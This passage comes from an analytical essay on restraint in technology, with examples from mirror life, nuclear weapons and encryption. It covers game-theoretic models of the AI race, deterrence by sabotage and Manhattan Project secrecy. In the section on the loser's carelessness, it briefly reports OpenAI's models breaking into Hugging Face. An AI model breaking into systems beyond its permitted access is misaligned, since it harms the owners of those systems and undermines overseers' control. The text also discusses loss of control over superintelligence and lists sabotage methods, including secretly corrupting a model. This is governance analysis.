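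Many of these countries could rely on an ally's weapons, so they gave up less than it seems. Others, such as South Africa, gave up the bomb once they felt less threatened. A country might similarly forgo its own frontier AI if a trusted ally would share the benefits. That would reduce the number of competitors, but the ally would still build the dangerous system.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds that scholars also draw lessons from the Baruch Plan, a failed 1946 US proposal for international control of atomic energy. They conclude that a rival is unlikely to accept a plan that locks in the other side's lead. They also note that great powers did seriously discuss avoiding an arms race, which suggests that a disruptive technology can briefly make ambitious agreements possible.

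### Mirror life

The most recent call for abstention concerns mirror bacteria, which biologists can't build yet but might one day. The molecules of life have a handedness, like gloves. DNA twists one way, and the building blocks of proteins are nearly all left-handed. Mirror bacteria would be made entirely from molecules of the opposite handedness. In December 2024, Kate Adamala and 37 other scientists warned in the journal *Science* that such bacteria might evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants, and spread with few natural predators.

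"Confronting risks of mirror life", a 2024 paper in Science, recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria and that funders not support attempts, unless convincing evidence emerged that it would be safe. The paper did not object to making individual mirror molecules, which might be useful as drugs. Kate Adamala, who co-wrote it, had been working towards a mirror cell and stopped.

The mirror bacteria case resembles the fear of superintelligence more closely than the other cases do, because one mistake could harm the whole world and the warning came from people who might have done the work. But the scientists thought mirror bacteria were at least ten years away, so two years without one doesn't prove that their call has worked. The people who stopped also gave up a research project rather than a large company.

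### How AI compares

The conditions that made restraint easier are mostly weaker for AI:

| Technology | Expected profit | Military value | Capable actors | Ease of detection | Agreement about the danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Uncertain, though investors soon saw it | Possible, but not the main incentive | A small but growing number of laboratories | Hard to see, but one agency funded most American work | Scientists disagreed but complied |
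| Human cloning | Small | Very little | Few skilled teams | Hard before a birth | Broad ethical opposition |
| Heritable gene editing | Possibly large | Little at present | Many laboratories and clinics | Hard before a birth | Broad agreement that it is too early, with some companies dissenting |
| Hydrogen bomb, 1949 | Almost none | Enormous | Two states | Tests were easy to detect, design work was not | Advisers opposed it, other scientists and officials did not |
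| Nuclear weapons in further states | Almost none | Enormous | Dozens of states | Fairly easy, because fuel plants are large | Broad, especially about other countries' bombs |
| Mirror life | Modest and distant | Little, since it could harm its user | None yet | Probably hard | Strong among the scientists who raised the alarm |
| Frontier AI | Trillions of dollars | Very large | About a dozen companies, mostly in two countries | Large data centres are visible, their use is not | Widespread worry, no agreement on slowing down |

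AI is clearly easier to restrict than gene editing in one respect, because frontier models depend on a few companies and on chips that governments can track. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes a plan to gather large groups of AI chips in monitored data centres and forbid training above a set amount of computation. AI Impacts points out that without monitoring, outsiders may not be able to tell whether a data centre is training an AI or updating a search engine.

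Agreement about the danger is harder to judge. Many AI researchers fear extinction, but about as many want faster progress as want slower. The public seems more cautious. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) cites a poll in which 64% of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. Public opposition did much to hold back nuclear power, though opponents could point to accidents such as Chernobyl and Fukushima.

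AI looks harder to stop than nuclear weapons or geoengineering because it could bring both profit and military power. Nuclear weapons gave states power but offered private investors no vast consumer market. Geoengineering could benefit nearly everyone but would make few people rich. A government that wanted to stop AI would have to resist both its own companies and its fear of foreign armies.

### Whether restraint works only when the prize is small

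Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue in *The future of AI is already written* that efforts to prevent a technology fail when it offers quick and overwhelming economic or military gains. They say countries could restrict nuclear power because they had coal, oil and gas, but many built and kept nuclear weapons because nothing could replace them. Human cloning, they say, would take decades or centuries to give anyone a competitive advantage. AI that can do every job, they argue, would offer both economic and military gains quickly and on an overwhelming scale.

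Proponents of the inevitability argument also argue that inventions follow almost automatically once the conditions are right. Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult independently discovered the same way to smelt aluminium in 1886. The Aztecs and the Spanish had no contact for more than ten thousand years, yet both built cities on grids, farmed with irrigation and used currency. The computing power to train GPT-4 became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained it two years later.

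The objection about the prize is serious, and the hydrogen bomb fits it well. The evidence from simultaneous invention is less relevant. Nobody was trying to stop Hall or Héroult, so we cannot infer from their discoveries what would have happened if governments had forbidden the research and controlled the materials. GPT-2 also complicates the example of GPT-4, because developers could have trained GPT-2 a decade before they did.

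The objection applies less well to nuclear weapons. If countries always built weapons that offered an irreplaceable military advantage, Sweden and dozens of other capable countries would have nuclear weapons. Their governments decided that owning them would be too dangerous or would alienate too many friendly countries. How much people want a technology depends partly on what they think will happen to its owner. A government convinced that it could not control superintelligence would have much less reason to want it first, though one that saw a 10% risk of losing control might still race to build it.

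Barnett and his co-authors run Mechanize, which aims to automate the whole economy, and their essay ends with an invitation to apply for jobs there. Luke Drago, a co-founder of Workshop Labs, replied that people can still influence which technologies arrive first. On that view, AI tools that help workers might arrive long before AI that replaces them, even if nobody can rule out the second kind for ever.

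### Delay and permanent abstention

Barnett and colleagues concede that people may be able to delay a technology, but say that people seem unable to forgo one entirely. This concession matters because many critics of AI companies, including the signatories of the *Statement on Superintelligence*, ask only for a delay.

People can call American restrictions on encryption a success or a failure, depending on which they want. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) treats the export rules as a precedent for controlling AI research, since they held back private use of the technology until 1996. Barnett and colleagues cite the American campaign against strong encryption as a failure, because the software spread around the world anyway. Both descriptions are fair, because the rules delayed the spread of encryption but could not keep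 it in government hands.

*Technology Speed Limits* (2026) uses a mathematical model to explain why developing a technology slowly can be valuable. In the model, society learns how dangerous a technology is partly by developing it and partly by waiting. Development is risky because nobody can undo it, while waiting postpones the benefits. Going slowly preserves the option of stopping later if the technology turns out to be too dangerous. However, a regulator would need authority over both American and Chinese developers to impose such a speed limit.

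The length of a delay also matters less than what people do with it. The scientists at Asilomar had to sort experiments by risk and match them with safety measures, a manageable task they could finish quickly before going back to work. AI researchers do not know how long alignment will take, and some think they need more capable models to make progress on it. A seven-month pause might be long enough to test one model properly but far too short to learn how to control superintelligence.

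Delaying a technology can sometimes lead to further delay. Each doubling of nuclear capacity used to make reactors cheaper by a steady percentage. After about 1970, regulation and public opposition reduced construction, so engineers had fewer chances to learn how to build cheaply and safely. Jeffrey Heninger, who researched that case for AI Impacts, argues in *muddling along is more likely than dystopia* that it is much easier to prevent innovation than to prevent an existing technology from spreading. Restrictions on selling AI might slow it in the same way by cutting the revenue that pays for new models. But a company with enough money could keep improving its models by deploying them internally, so a rule that covered only public releases could fail to restrict the most dangerous work.

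This history disproves the claim that people always build whatever they can. It also gives a reason to distrust confident predictions about AI, since the people who called human cloning inevitable sounded as sure as anyone does about AI now. Restraint has lasted for decades where a few funders, employers or governments controlled what researchers needed, and frontier AI depends on scarce chips and a few companies. But none of the technologies people held back promised both such large private profits and such military power, so these cases cannot show whether governments would hold back superintelligence, or for how long.

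These examples are even less encouraging for a company thinking of stopping alone. Mertz gave up her experiment, and her colleagues soon cloned genes without her. An appeal to every laboratory at once eventually stopped the riskiest experiments for a few months.

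## How competition and knowledge of rivals affect risk

An appeal to all laboratories at once to hold back can succeed if each would rather hold back than race when the others hold back too, but it will fail if each would rather race whatever the others do. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on other people's choices, describes both situations with small tables. Each table below shows one developer's payoffs as arbitrary numbers, where higher is better.

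In a prisoner's dilemma, racing is best whatever the rival does:

| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Developer restrains | 3 | 0 |
| Developer races | 4 | 1 |

A developer gets one point more by racing than by holding back, whatever the other does. Both therefore race and get 1 point each, although they would get 3 each if both held back. Promises to hold back do not help, because each developer would gain by breaking its own.

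In an assurance game, which some writers call a trust dilemma, restraint is best if the rival restrains too:

| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Developer restrains | 4 | 0 |
| Developer races | 3 | 1 |

Only the 3 and the 4 have changed places, so the developer now prefers joint restraint to racing alone, perhaps because it fears what it would build. But it still does not want to be the only one holding back, so it has to guess what its rival will do. If the rival holds back with probability p, restraint is worth 4p on average and racing is worth 3p + (1 − p), or 1 + 2p. Restraint is better when p is above 50%. At 40%, the developer expects 1.6 from restraint and 1.8 from racing, so it races even though both sides would prefer joint restraint. Other payoffs give other thresholds. In Katja Grace's game with a 50% chance of ruin, which is also an assurance game, p has to exceed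 80%.

People who say "if we don't build it, they will" usually have the first table in mind, but *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* disputes that this table describes the race. Which table applies depends largely on how much weight catastrophe gets. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, found that adding shared catastrophic risks to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation. Neither table fits the developers Holden Karnofsky worries about, who would rather race than have everyone stop.

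### When safety costs speed

A real developer also decides how careful to be. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a model of that decision from four elements:

- **Capability** is a team's skill at building AI. Each team gets a random amount between zero and some maximum. A high maximum means that skill matters more than taking risks.
- **Safety** is a level each team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety. The team with the highest score wins.
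- **Disaster** depends only on the winner. If its safety level is 0.7, its AI works with probability 70% and causes a disaster with probability 30%.
- **Enmity** runs from 0 to 1. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 minus enmity. At an enmity of 1, it thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster.

The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own.

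Suppose there are two teams and each knows the other's capability. If the leader chooses safety level s, the second team can overtake it only by choosing a level just below s minus the lead. Winning that way is worth almost s − lead to the second team, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − enmity) × s. It will therefore overtake if

s − lead > (1 − enmity) × s

which simplifies to s > lead ÷ enmity. The leader can foresee this, so it takes as many precautions as it can without making it worthwhile for the other team to overtake:

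leader's safety = lead ÷ enmity, up to a maximum of 1

With a lead of 0.1 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, so the chance of disaster is 80%. If the leader chose 0.3, the second team could win with a safety level just under 0.2, which is worth more to it than the 0.15 it would get by losing. When the leader chooses 0.2, the second team gets 0.1 whether it wins or loses, so it has no reason to cut safety further. The leader could choose complete safety without being overtaken only if its lead were at least 0.5.

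Adding teams makes this worse because it brings the best two closer in capability. The average gap between them is a third of the maximum capability with two teams and a sixth with five.

Armstrong and colleagues also considered teams that know less. If no team knows any capability, including its own, all of them choose the same safety level. A small cut in safety then buys a slightly better chance of winning, and each team cuts until the extra danger cancels that gain. If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take more risks than strong ones. For a maximum capability of 2 and an enmity of 1, the paper's formulas give these chances of disaster:

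| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33.3% | 66.7% |
| Everybody's | 41.7% | 67.2% |

Knowledge of rivals raises the risk here because it changes which teams take chances. When capabilities are private, disaster is likely only if the winner is weak, which can happen only if every team is weak. When they are public, a close race between the best two teams is enough to make disaster likely, however strong those teams are.

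Nick Bostrom drew on this kind of reasoning when he worried that openness would make the race closer, but these results seem to favour secrecy only slightly. Secrecy can only move developers from the bottom row to the middle one, since a company that hides its capabilities still knows them itself. With five teams, that lowers the risk by half a percentage point, while reducing the number of teams from five to two lowers it by about 25 points. Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging groups to merge. They also recommend building trust, which they note secrecy can hinder.

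Knowledge doesn't always increase the danger, either. The paper's abstract says that it does, but a later passage makes an exception for cases where enmity is low and skill matters little. With two teams and both enmity and maximum capability at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 78% if each team knows only its own capability and 67% if all capabilities are public. The rule that extra teams add risk also has an exception. If skill matters a great deal and capabilities are private, more teams make it less likely that the winner is a weak team that took risks. At an enmity of 0.5 and a maximum capability of 5, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 3% to 1.3%.

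The model looks too pessimistic for the AI industry of late 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic were about a week apart in November, a tiny fraction of the time that complete safety would probably take, so the model predicts they would take almost no precautions. Yet both companies had recently delayed work on new models for safety. They may dislike each other less than the bitter rivals in the model do, or they may fear regulators, customers and their own staff, which the model leaves out.

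### How luck changes the effect of information

In *Racing to the Precipice*, the team with the highest score always wins, even if it is ahead by a hair. Research seldom works like that. A weaker team may happen on the right idea first, and Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added this element of luck. In their model, two states compete for a dangerous military technology, and the chance that a state wins is

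1 ÷ (1 + exp(−m × its lead in score))

The number m measures how decisive a lead is in the race. A state with a lead of 0.1 wins 50% of the time if m is 0, 62% if m is 5 and over 99% if m is 50. The older model is the case in which m is infinite.

Luck generally makes the race safer, because states gain less by sacrificing safety. It can also determine whether public knowledge of capabilities makes the race safer or more dangerous. If states learn that they are far apart in capability, both can be more careful, but if they learn that they are close, both sacrifice safety. In a decisive race, the added danger when states are close can outweigh the added safety when they are far apart, making public knowledge more dangerous. When luck matters more, the added safety is larger and public knowledge is safer. In the main worked example, with an enmity of 0.9 and a maximum capability of 1.44, the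 change comes when m is about 6. States that know nobody's capability, including their own, are still at least as safe as those that know only their own.

The paper's historical examples show both effects. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force believed it was far behind and hurried to catch up. By 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. If American officials had known the true number, they might have felt less need to rush. By contrast, the launch of Sputnik in October 1957 revealed a real Soviet achievement to a rival close behind. President Eisenhower, who had given the American satellite programme low priority, then sped it up, and the United States launched its own satellite four months later.

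These cases illustrate the model but cannot test it, because Emery-Xu and colleagues picked them to fit its categories. The missile case is about false information. It supports disclosures that a rival can verify, and shows that a boast without evidence can do more harm than saying nothing. Sputnik shows that news of a rival's success can speed up a programme, but the space race endangered mostly its participants.

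Another of their changes to the model lets the loser's carelessness cause a disaster too. This raises the risk whatever the states know about each other, because each bears the full burden of its own precautions but shares the benefit with its rival. This version seems to fit AI better than one in which only the winner can cause a disaster. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face while the race was still going on, and a company in third place could have a similar accident.

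Models differ on whether a longer lead reduces risk. In *Racing to the Precipice*, a larger gap never makes the leader less safe. But Emery-Xu and colleagues describe a model by Stafford and others in which a larger gap lowers the risk when enmity is low and raises it when enmity is high. *Safety Not Guaranteed* similarly finds that a laggard will hold back from a risky technology until it catches up if the two sides are only moderately hostile or the laggard is not very capable. A laggard with little to lose may instead gamble on the technology. If so, American export controls that widen the lead over China could allow more time for safety or provoke such a gamble, depending on how China's leaders view defeat.

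The case for hiding capabilities is therefore strongest when rivals are close and hostile and a small advantage settles the outcome. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect this near the end of a race or in a mature field, and think disclosure is safer earlier. Frontier AI has features of both stages. Dario Amodei's claim that powerful AI almost emerges from enough data and computation implies that progress is predictable and the race decisive. But the companies keep overtaking one another by small margins, and an unexpected idea such as reasoning models can change which company leads. Nobody has estimated m for AI, so the models cannot show whether companies should publish their capabilities.

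### Why a state might not want to race

Governments that race for superintelligence must weigh losing to an enemy against losing control of what they build. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* compares these outcomes by giving each a numerical value. A safe victory is worth 1, and a safe defeat is worth 0 if the winner takes everything. In a catastrophe, both states lose C, which may be far larger than 1. A state that pauses creates no risk of catastrophe, while a state that races develops the technology faster but has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe if it wins.

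For two equally capable states that are fairly sure superintelligence is possible, the paper's formulas imply three outcomes:

- If C is below about 1.6, both states race.
- If C is between 1.6 and 8.9, they are in an assurance game, and each pauses only if it trusts the other to.
- If C is above 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does.

When one state is well ahead, a fourth outcome is possible, in which the leader pauses and the laggard tries to overtake it.

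A government that considered human extinction a hundred times as bad as victory would be good should therefore stop on its own. Governments have not stopped, which suggests that they put the odds of catastrophe much lower than 15% or do not weigh extinction against victory this way. The model also makes pausing look more attractive than a ban would be, because one of the two states still goes on to win a completely safe superintelligence after both pause, whereas neither would under a lasting ban.

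Katzke and Futerman (2024) reach a similar conclusion in *The Manhattan Trap* without estimating any risk. They assume, as people who want America to race do, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and care above all about survival. They argue that, under these assumptions, the race is self-defeating because the winner would have to overcome three dangers.

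One risk of racing to build superintelligence is war. If superintelligence could disable China's nuclear deterrent, China would have good reason to attack the American project before it succeeded. America could avoid this only if China did not understand the stakes, could not see the project, or thought it might win the race itself. But if China did not understand the stakes, America would have no need to race. Hiding such a large project would be very hard. And if China thought it could win, the race would be so close that America would have no time to spare for safety. America would also lose its lead if Chinese spies could steal the technology. If they could not, China would have more reason to attack.

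The next danger is losing control of the technology, which would be disastrous if it could defeat every army on Earth. It would also have to improve very quickly to give anyone a decisive advantage before rivals caught up, leaving little time to develop ways of controlling it. Finally, a superintelligence that did obey orders would give the few people in charge of it the same advantage over their fellow citizens, so America might lose its own democracy even if it defeated a foreign dictatorship.

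Katzke and Futerman conclude that states are in an assurance game. Their illustrative payoffs are 10 for joint restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for joint racing and 0 for restraining alone. (This reads their table with the column player's payoff first in each pair, the only order that fits their argument.) On these payoffs, a state does better by restraining itself if the chance that the other will do the same is more than one in nine. It could therefore hold back even if it thought the other would probably cheat, so inspections would not have to be perfect.

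The argument works well against someone who holds both starting beliefs with confidence. It is weaker against someone who considers a decisive advantage merely possible, because a government may want to insure against that possibility without expecting a war over it. It doesn't apply to anyone who wants powerful AI for its profits or as one useful weapon among many. The low threshold also comes from payoffs chosen for illustration. Katzke and Futerman give an example in which racing makes sense: America sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, but a 20% chance that China will build it if America does not. They propose an agreement to remove the risk of China building it.

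A government's beliefs about its rival can matter more than its own wishes. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that an official commission advised Congress in 2024 to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI, and that President Trump says "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" They judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. If they are right, American talk of a race could persuade China to start one, and China's response would then seem to justify America's racing.

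### Deterrence by sabotage

Governments might also hold each other back by threats. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, named after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state tried to dominate the world with AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, and knowing this would deter states from trying. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists ways to sabotage a project, from cyberattacks and secretly corrupting a model to destroying data centres or the factories that supply their chips. It considers such a stand-off a possible default, since states may come to threaten one another like this without anyone planning it.

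The idea of deterring rivals by threatening sabotage tries to make use of the danger of war described in *The Manhattan Trap*. Both arguments rest on the judgement that a great power would act to stop a rival from gaining a permanent advantage. But nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, whereas sabotage has to come before the rival succeeds, so a saboteur must know roughly how close the rival is.

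Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, argues that monitoring rivals' AI progress is harder than the deterrence plan assumes. Satellites can find a large data centre, but they cannot show which model it is training or whether a new algorithm has doubled its effectiveness. Progress could also speed up sharply once AI does most of the research. Analysts at West Point's Modern War Institute similarly question whether states would recognise the critical threshold before a rival crossed it. A government may therefore miss the signs and act too late, or misread them and attack a harmless project.

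MIRI's *Refining MAIM* agrees that states cannot be expected to ignore a rival's unrestricted AI development, but doubts that the proposed threats would keep the peace. Nobody has defined a clear line that a rival must not cross, or shown how to monitor one. Sabotage also might not stop a determined state for long, since a cyberattack may delay it by only a few weeks. Because the stakes are so high and so much is uncertain, a government's judgement about whether to strike could change from one month to the next.

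Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that capable states would probably threaten sabotage anyway, so the sensible course is to make those threats more stable. *Superintelligence Strategy* itself called for transparency and inspections. That is a reasonable answer to the objection about observation, but it also reduces the need for sabotage, because two governments that let each other inspect their largest AI projects would already have much of what they needed for an agreement.

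Uncertainty about rivals' capabilities is dangerous even if nobody attempts sabotage. Rendall and colleagues observe that AI capabilities can't be counted like aircraft or missiles, and that current tests are imprecise. Two states could each conclude that they were stronger and go to war. In the model in *Racing to the Precipice*, ignorance of capabilities made every team more careful, because the teams could only build faster or slower and could not attack each other.

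Teams in that model learn how strong their rivals are, while a state in an assurance game needs to know whether its rival is keeping to an agreement. An inspector might be able to confirm that no data centre was exceeding an agreed limit on training without revealing how good anyone's algorithms were. Someone can therefore think that companies should keep their capabilities private and still want governments to inspect those companies.

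### How people behave in a race

Few researchers have tested these ideas on people. The most direct attempt is *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), an online experiment with 338 participants. Each participant played a company racing against one other. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. From the fifth round on, the game had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. The player who had gone furthest by the end won 100 units of game money, which the players split if they tied.

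Unsafe choices raised a player's risk of a setback, which wiped out all their earnings. The researchers set the maximum risk at 10%, 60% or 90% for different groups, and a player who chose Unsafe half the time faced half the maximum. Only winners and tied players could suffer a setback.

The design created a strong temptation to choose Unsafe. In an average game, two players who always chose Safe would earn 59 units each. If they always chose Unsafe with a maximum risk of 90%, they could expect to earn about 7 each. But a player who chose Unsafe just once in nine rounds, against an opponent who never did, would win the whole prize at a 10% risk of a setback.

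The researchers registered two predictions in advance, and both failed. People chose Unsafe about equally often whether the maximum risk was 60% or 90%, and their attitude to risk, measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, did not predict how they played. The paper emphasises findings from later exploration of the data, the clearest being that people copied their opponents. For a player who was level with their opponent and had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were nearly twice as high if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe.

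The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. When both players in a pair had just chosen Safe, players who were behind were more likely to switch to Unsafe, but this result was barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the pattern disappeared or slightly reversed. The experiment also cannot show that competition caused the risk-taking, because every player had a competitor.

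Setbacks in the experiment also hurt only the player who took the risk. The main fear about AI is that one developer's gamble will kill other people, and players might have taken more or less risk if it had also endangered their opponents. Since both players could always see each other's progress, the experiment did not test the effects of secrecy. A useful follow-up would hide the scores from some pairs and make a setback ruin both players. This would test the main prediction of *Racing to the Precipice* and cost only as much as another online study.

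War games let people use a wider range of actions. Katzke and Futerman cite one, described by Gruetzemacher and others in 2024, in which states that had fallen behind in the race regularly got into direct military conflict. Gruetzemacher and his co-authors argue that a state that was behind would probably feel justified in attacking, because without an existing treaty to protect its autonomy, it could see the leader's AI as a threat to its survival. Players may take more risks than they would in office, where they and their families would be in danger, so the game is better evidence of how a war could start than of how likely one is.

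### What the models leave out

The developers in these models know how dangerous their choices are. A team in *Racing to the Precipice* that picks a safety level of 0.2 knows it is accepting an 80% chance of disaster. Real developers disagree about whether the risk is 1% or 90%, and one that expects no disaster will race even without the pressure the models describe. The most optimistic developer may also move fastest, so the winner could well be the company that most underestimates the danger. Better evidence about alignment might therefore reduce the risk more than better information about rivals.

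Most of the models also treat safety work only as a disadvantage to the developer doing it. But some safety work makes a product more reliable and easier to sell, and a company can share what it learns with competitors. Grace's own model allows for this sharing, but *Racing to the Precipice* does not.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* lists several simplifications in its model: states choose once instead of adjusting as they go, they must either race or pause completely, and the race ends with the first superintelligence, although the loser might still build another. It also treats each country as one rational decision-maker, but an American president has to think about the next election. A government may race because its companies lobby for it, even if the country would be better off stopping.

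In *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander argues that being first to develop AI may not bring a lasting advantage. Inventors competed over electricity, cars and computers, but no winner permanently changed the balance of power, and every developed country now has all three. If AI is similar, a country six months behind has slightly worse AI and can catch up. Being first is decisive only if AI suddenly improves itself so much that rivals can't catch up, and in that case its makers would have the least chance of correcting it. People who dismiss that possibility therefore have little reason to insist on winning. Alexander was sceptical of such a leap, partly because of limits on computing power. Companies now report the early stages of recursive self-improvement, which makes the leap easier to imagine, but a short lead may still be worth much less than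 models of the race assume.

*Racing to the Precipice* fixes the number of competitors from the start and gives them all the same values. Its model can therefore show why another competitor usually adds to the danger, but it cannot represent an unusually careful newcomer or a company that might leave. To help Anthropic decide whether to stay, the model would need at least one team that cared more about avoiding disaster than the others and could drop out.

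## How secret programmes have worked out

Models of a race usually treat a developer's capabilities as either public or private. But in real programmes, a government can hide a project from its own parliament while a foreign spy reads the designs, so it matters who finds out. People who would build dangerous AI in secret rely on the claims that they can keep their secrets from rivals, that this secrecy slows the race, and that a small closed group can judge the danger well. The Manhattan Project, in which the United States and its allies built the first atomic bombs, is a test of all three claims.

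### The physicists' silence

Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann split uranium atoms in Berlin in December 1938 and published their result within weeks. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, saw that each splitting atom might release enough neutrons to split others, and that such a chain reaction could make a bomb possible. In February 1939 he began asking colleagues not to publish results on chain reactions, because German scientists would see them.

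Enrico Fermi reluctantly agreed, but the plan failed because one team, Frédéric Joliot-Curie's in Paris, published anyway. It reported in March that fission releases neutrons, and in April that each fission releases about 3.5 of them. Within days, scientists wrote to two German government departments about the military uses of uranium.

The next attempt, in 1940, went better. The physicist Gregory Breit set up a committee that read papers on uranium before American journals printed them and asked authors to hold back the sensitive ones. By then Fermi and Szilard had found that very pure graphite absorbed few enough neutrons for use in a reactor, and they did not publish the measurement. In Germany, Walther Bothe measured graphite in early 1941, apparently with impure samples, and concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons. The German project relied instead on heavy water, which was scarce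 and came from a Norwegian plant that the Allies repeatedly attacked. Historians disagree about how much the mistake mattered, since some German scientists knew that purer graphite might work. The graphite case is still probably the best example of a withheld result slowing a rival.

The same silence alerted another country. In early 1942 Georgy Flerov, a young Soviet physicist serving in the air force, searched foreign journals in a university library in Voronezh for responses to a discovery he had helped to make. He found that American and British physicists had stopped publishing on fission. He concluded that they were working on a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin. His letter was not the only reason the Soviet Union started its own project, because spies had been sending Moscow reports on British bomb research since the previous autumn. But Flerov had inferred the bomb work from the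 absence of papers, and a company that suddenly stopped publishing research or releasing models might give its rivals a similar clue.

### Hidden from Congress but not from Stalin

The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion and employed roughly 125,000 people at its peak, most of whom did not know what they were making. Officials hid the money in the army's budget. In 1943 a Senate committee on war spending began asking about a huge site in Washington state. Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, asked the committee's chairman, Harry Truman, to drop the matter, and he did. In 1944 officials briefed seven leaders of the House and Senate on the project. Truman learned the full story only in April 1945, after Roosevelt's death made him President.

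By then Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, two physicists at the Los Alamos laboratory, were passing information about the bomb to the Soviet Union, neither knowing about the other. In July 1945, when Truman told Stalin that America had a new weapon of unusual force, Stalin hardly reacted. He had known about the project longer than Truman had. In an essay for the AI Futures Project, Daniel Kokotajlo points out that Stalin was better informed than Congress, and says the bomb project's leaders hid it from Congress partly because they feared losing their funding.

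The secrecy had some value despite the spying. The Soviet Union tested a close copy of the American plutonium bomb in August 1949, and historians often estimate that espionage saved it one or two years. But Soviet scientists still had to find uranium, build reactors and check that the stolen information was true. They also learned a good deal from public information. The bombing of Hiroshima showed that an atomic bomb would work, and six days later the American government published an official account of the methods its scientists had used.

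The claim that secrecy slowed the wartime race is harder to defend. The Allies hurried because they feared a German bomb, but German officials had decided in 1942 not to attempt a full-scale programme. German secrecy left the Allies to imagine a close competitor, much as Khrushchev's boasts about missiles later misled the Americans. Soviet secrecy, by contrast, led the Americans to underestimate Soviet progress. In the summer of 1949, the Central Intelligence Agency still thought mid-1953 was the most likely date for a Soviet bomb.

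### A danger judged behind closed doors

In the summer of 1942 the physicist Edward Teller suggested to a small group meeting at Berkeley that an atomic bomb might get hot enough to fuse the nitrogen in the air. If each fusion set off others, the fire would spread around the Earth and kill everyone. Hans Bethe did the calculations and soon decided it could not happen. Teller and two colleagues later studied the question more fully and found that the burning air would always lose energy faster than it produced it. Their report is dated August 1946, more than a year after the first test, and recommended further work because the argument was complex and rested on little experimental evidence.

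The group was right, and this is the strongest example in favour of trusting closed groups. But the physicists were among the best in the world, argued freely with one another, and could calculate the answer from laws they already understood. Kokotajlo expects the builders of AGI to have similar arguments with "fewer calculations and more speculation". He compares them to rocket engineers, whose rockets still explode despite detailed simulations based on well-understood physics. Nobody has equivalent laws for predicting what goals a model will acquire in training.

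Weapons scientists also made serious mistakes. On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb called Castle Bravo at Bikini Atoll. Its designers at Los Alamos expected an explosion equal to about 6 million tons of TNT, but it was equal to 15 million, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute almost nothing. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died that September. The designers were another closed group, working in the same laboratory and on the same kind of physics as the group that made the calculation about the atmosphere. A similar mistake in that calculation would have killed everyone.

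No one outside the project had agreed to take the risk either, and better physics would not have changed that. Almost no elected politician knew enough to ask whether a bomb was worth even a tiny chance of destroying the world.

### When the reason for building disappeared

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, joined the Manhattan Project because he feared that Hitler would get an atomic bomb and thought that only the threat of another could stop him from using it. This was an early form of the inevitability argument. According to Rotblat's later account, General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, said at a dinner in March 1944 that its real purpose was to subdue the Russians. Late that year James Chadwick, who led the British team, told him that the Germans had apparently given up on building a bomb. Rotblat asked to leave and sailed for Britain in December.

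Rotblat is usually described as the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds. Security officers had suspected him of planning to spy for the Soviet Union, and he had to promise not to tell his colleagues why he was leaving. He later wrote that many of those who stayed were curious to see whether the theory was right and meant to discuss the bomb's use afterwards. Others, he wrote, hoped to end the war with Japan and save American lives, and some feared for their careers. The work sped up after Germany surrendered in May 1945.

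Secrecy does not fully explain this, since everyone at Los Alamos knew that Germany had surrendered. But it made objections easier to contain. Rotblat's colleagues could not debate his reasons. In July, Szilard and about 70 other scientists in Chicago signed a petition urging Truman to show restraint, but the project's leaders controlled how it reached him. Truman apparently never saw it before the bombs fell, and the army then classified it.

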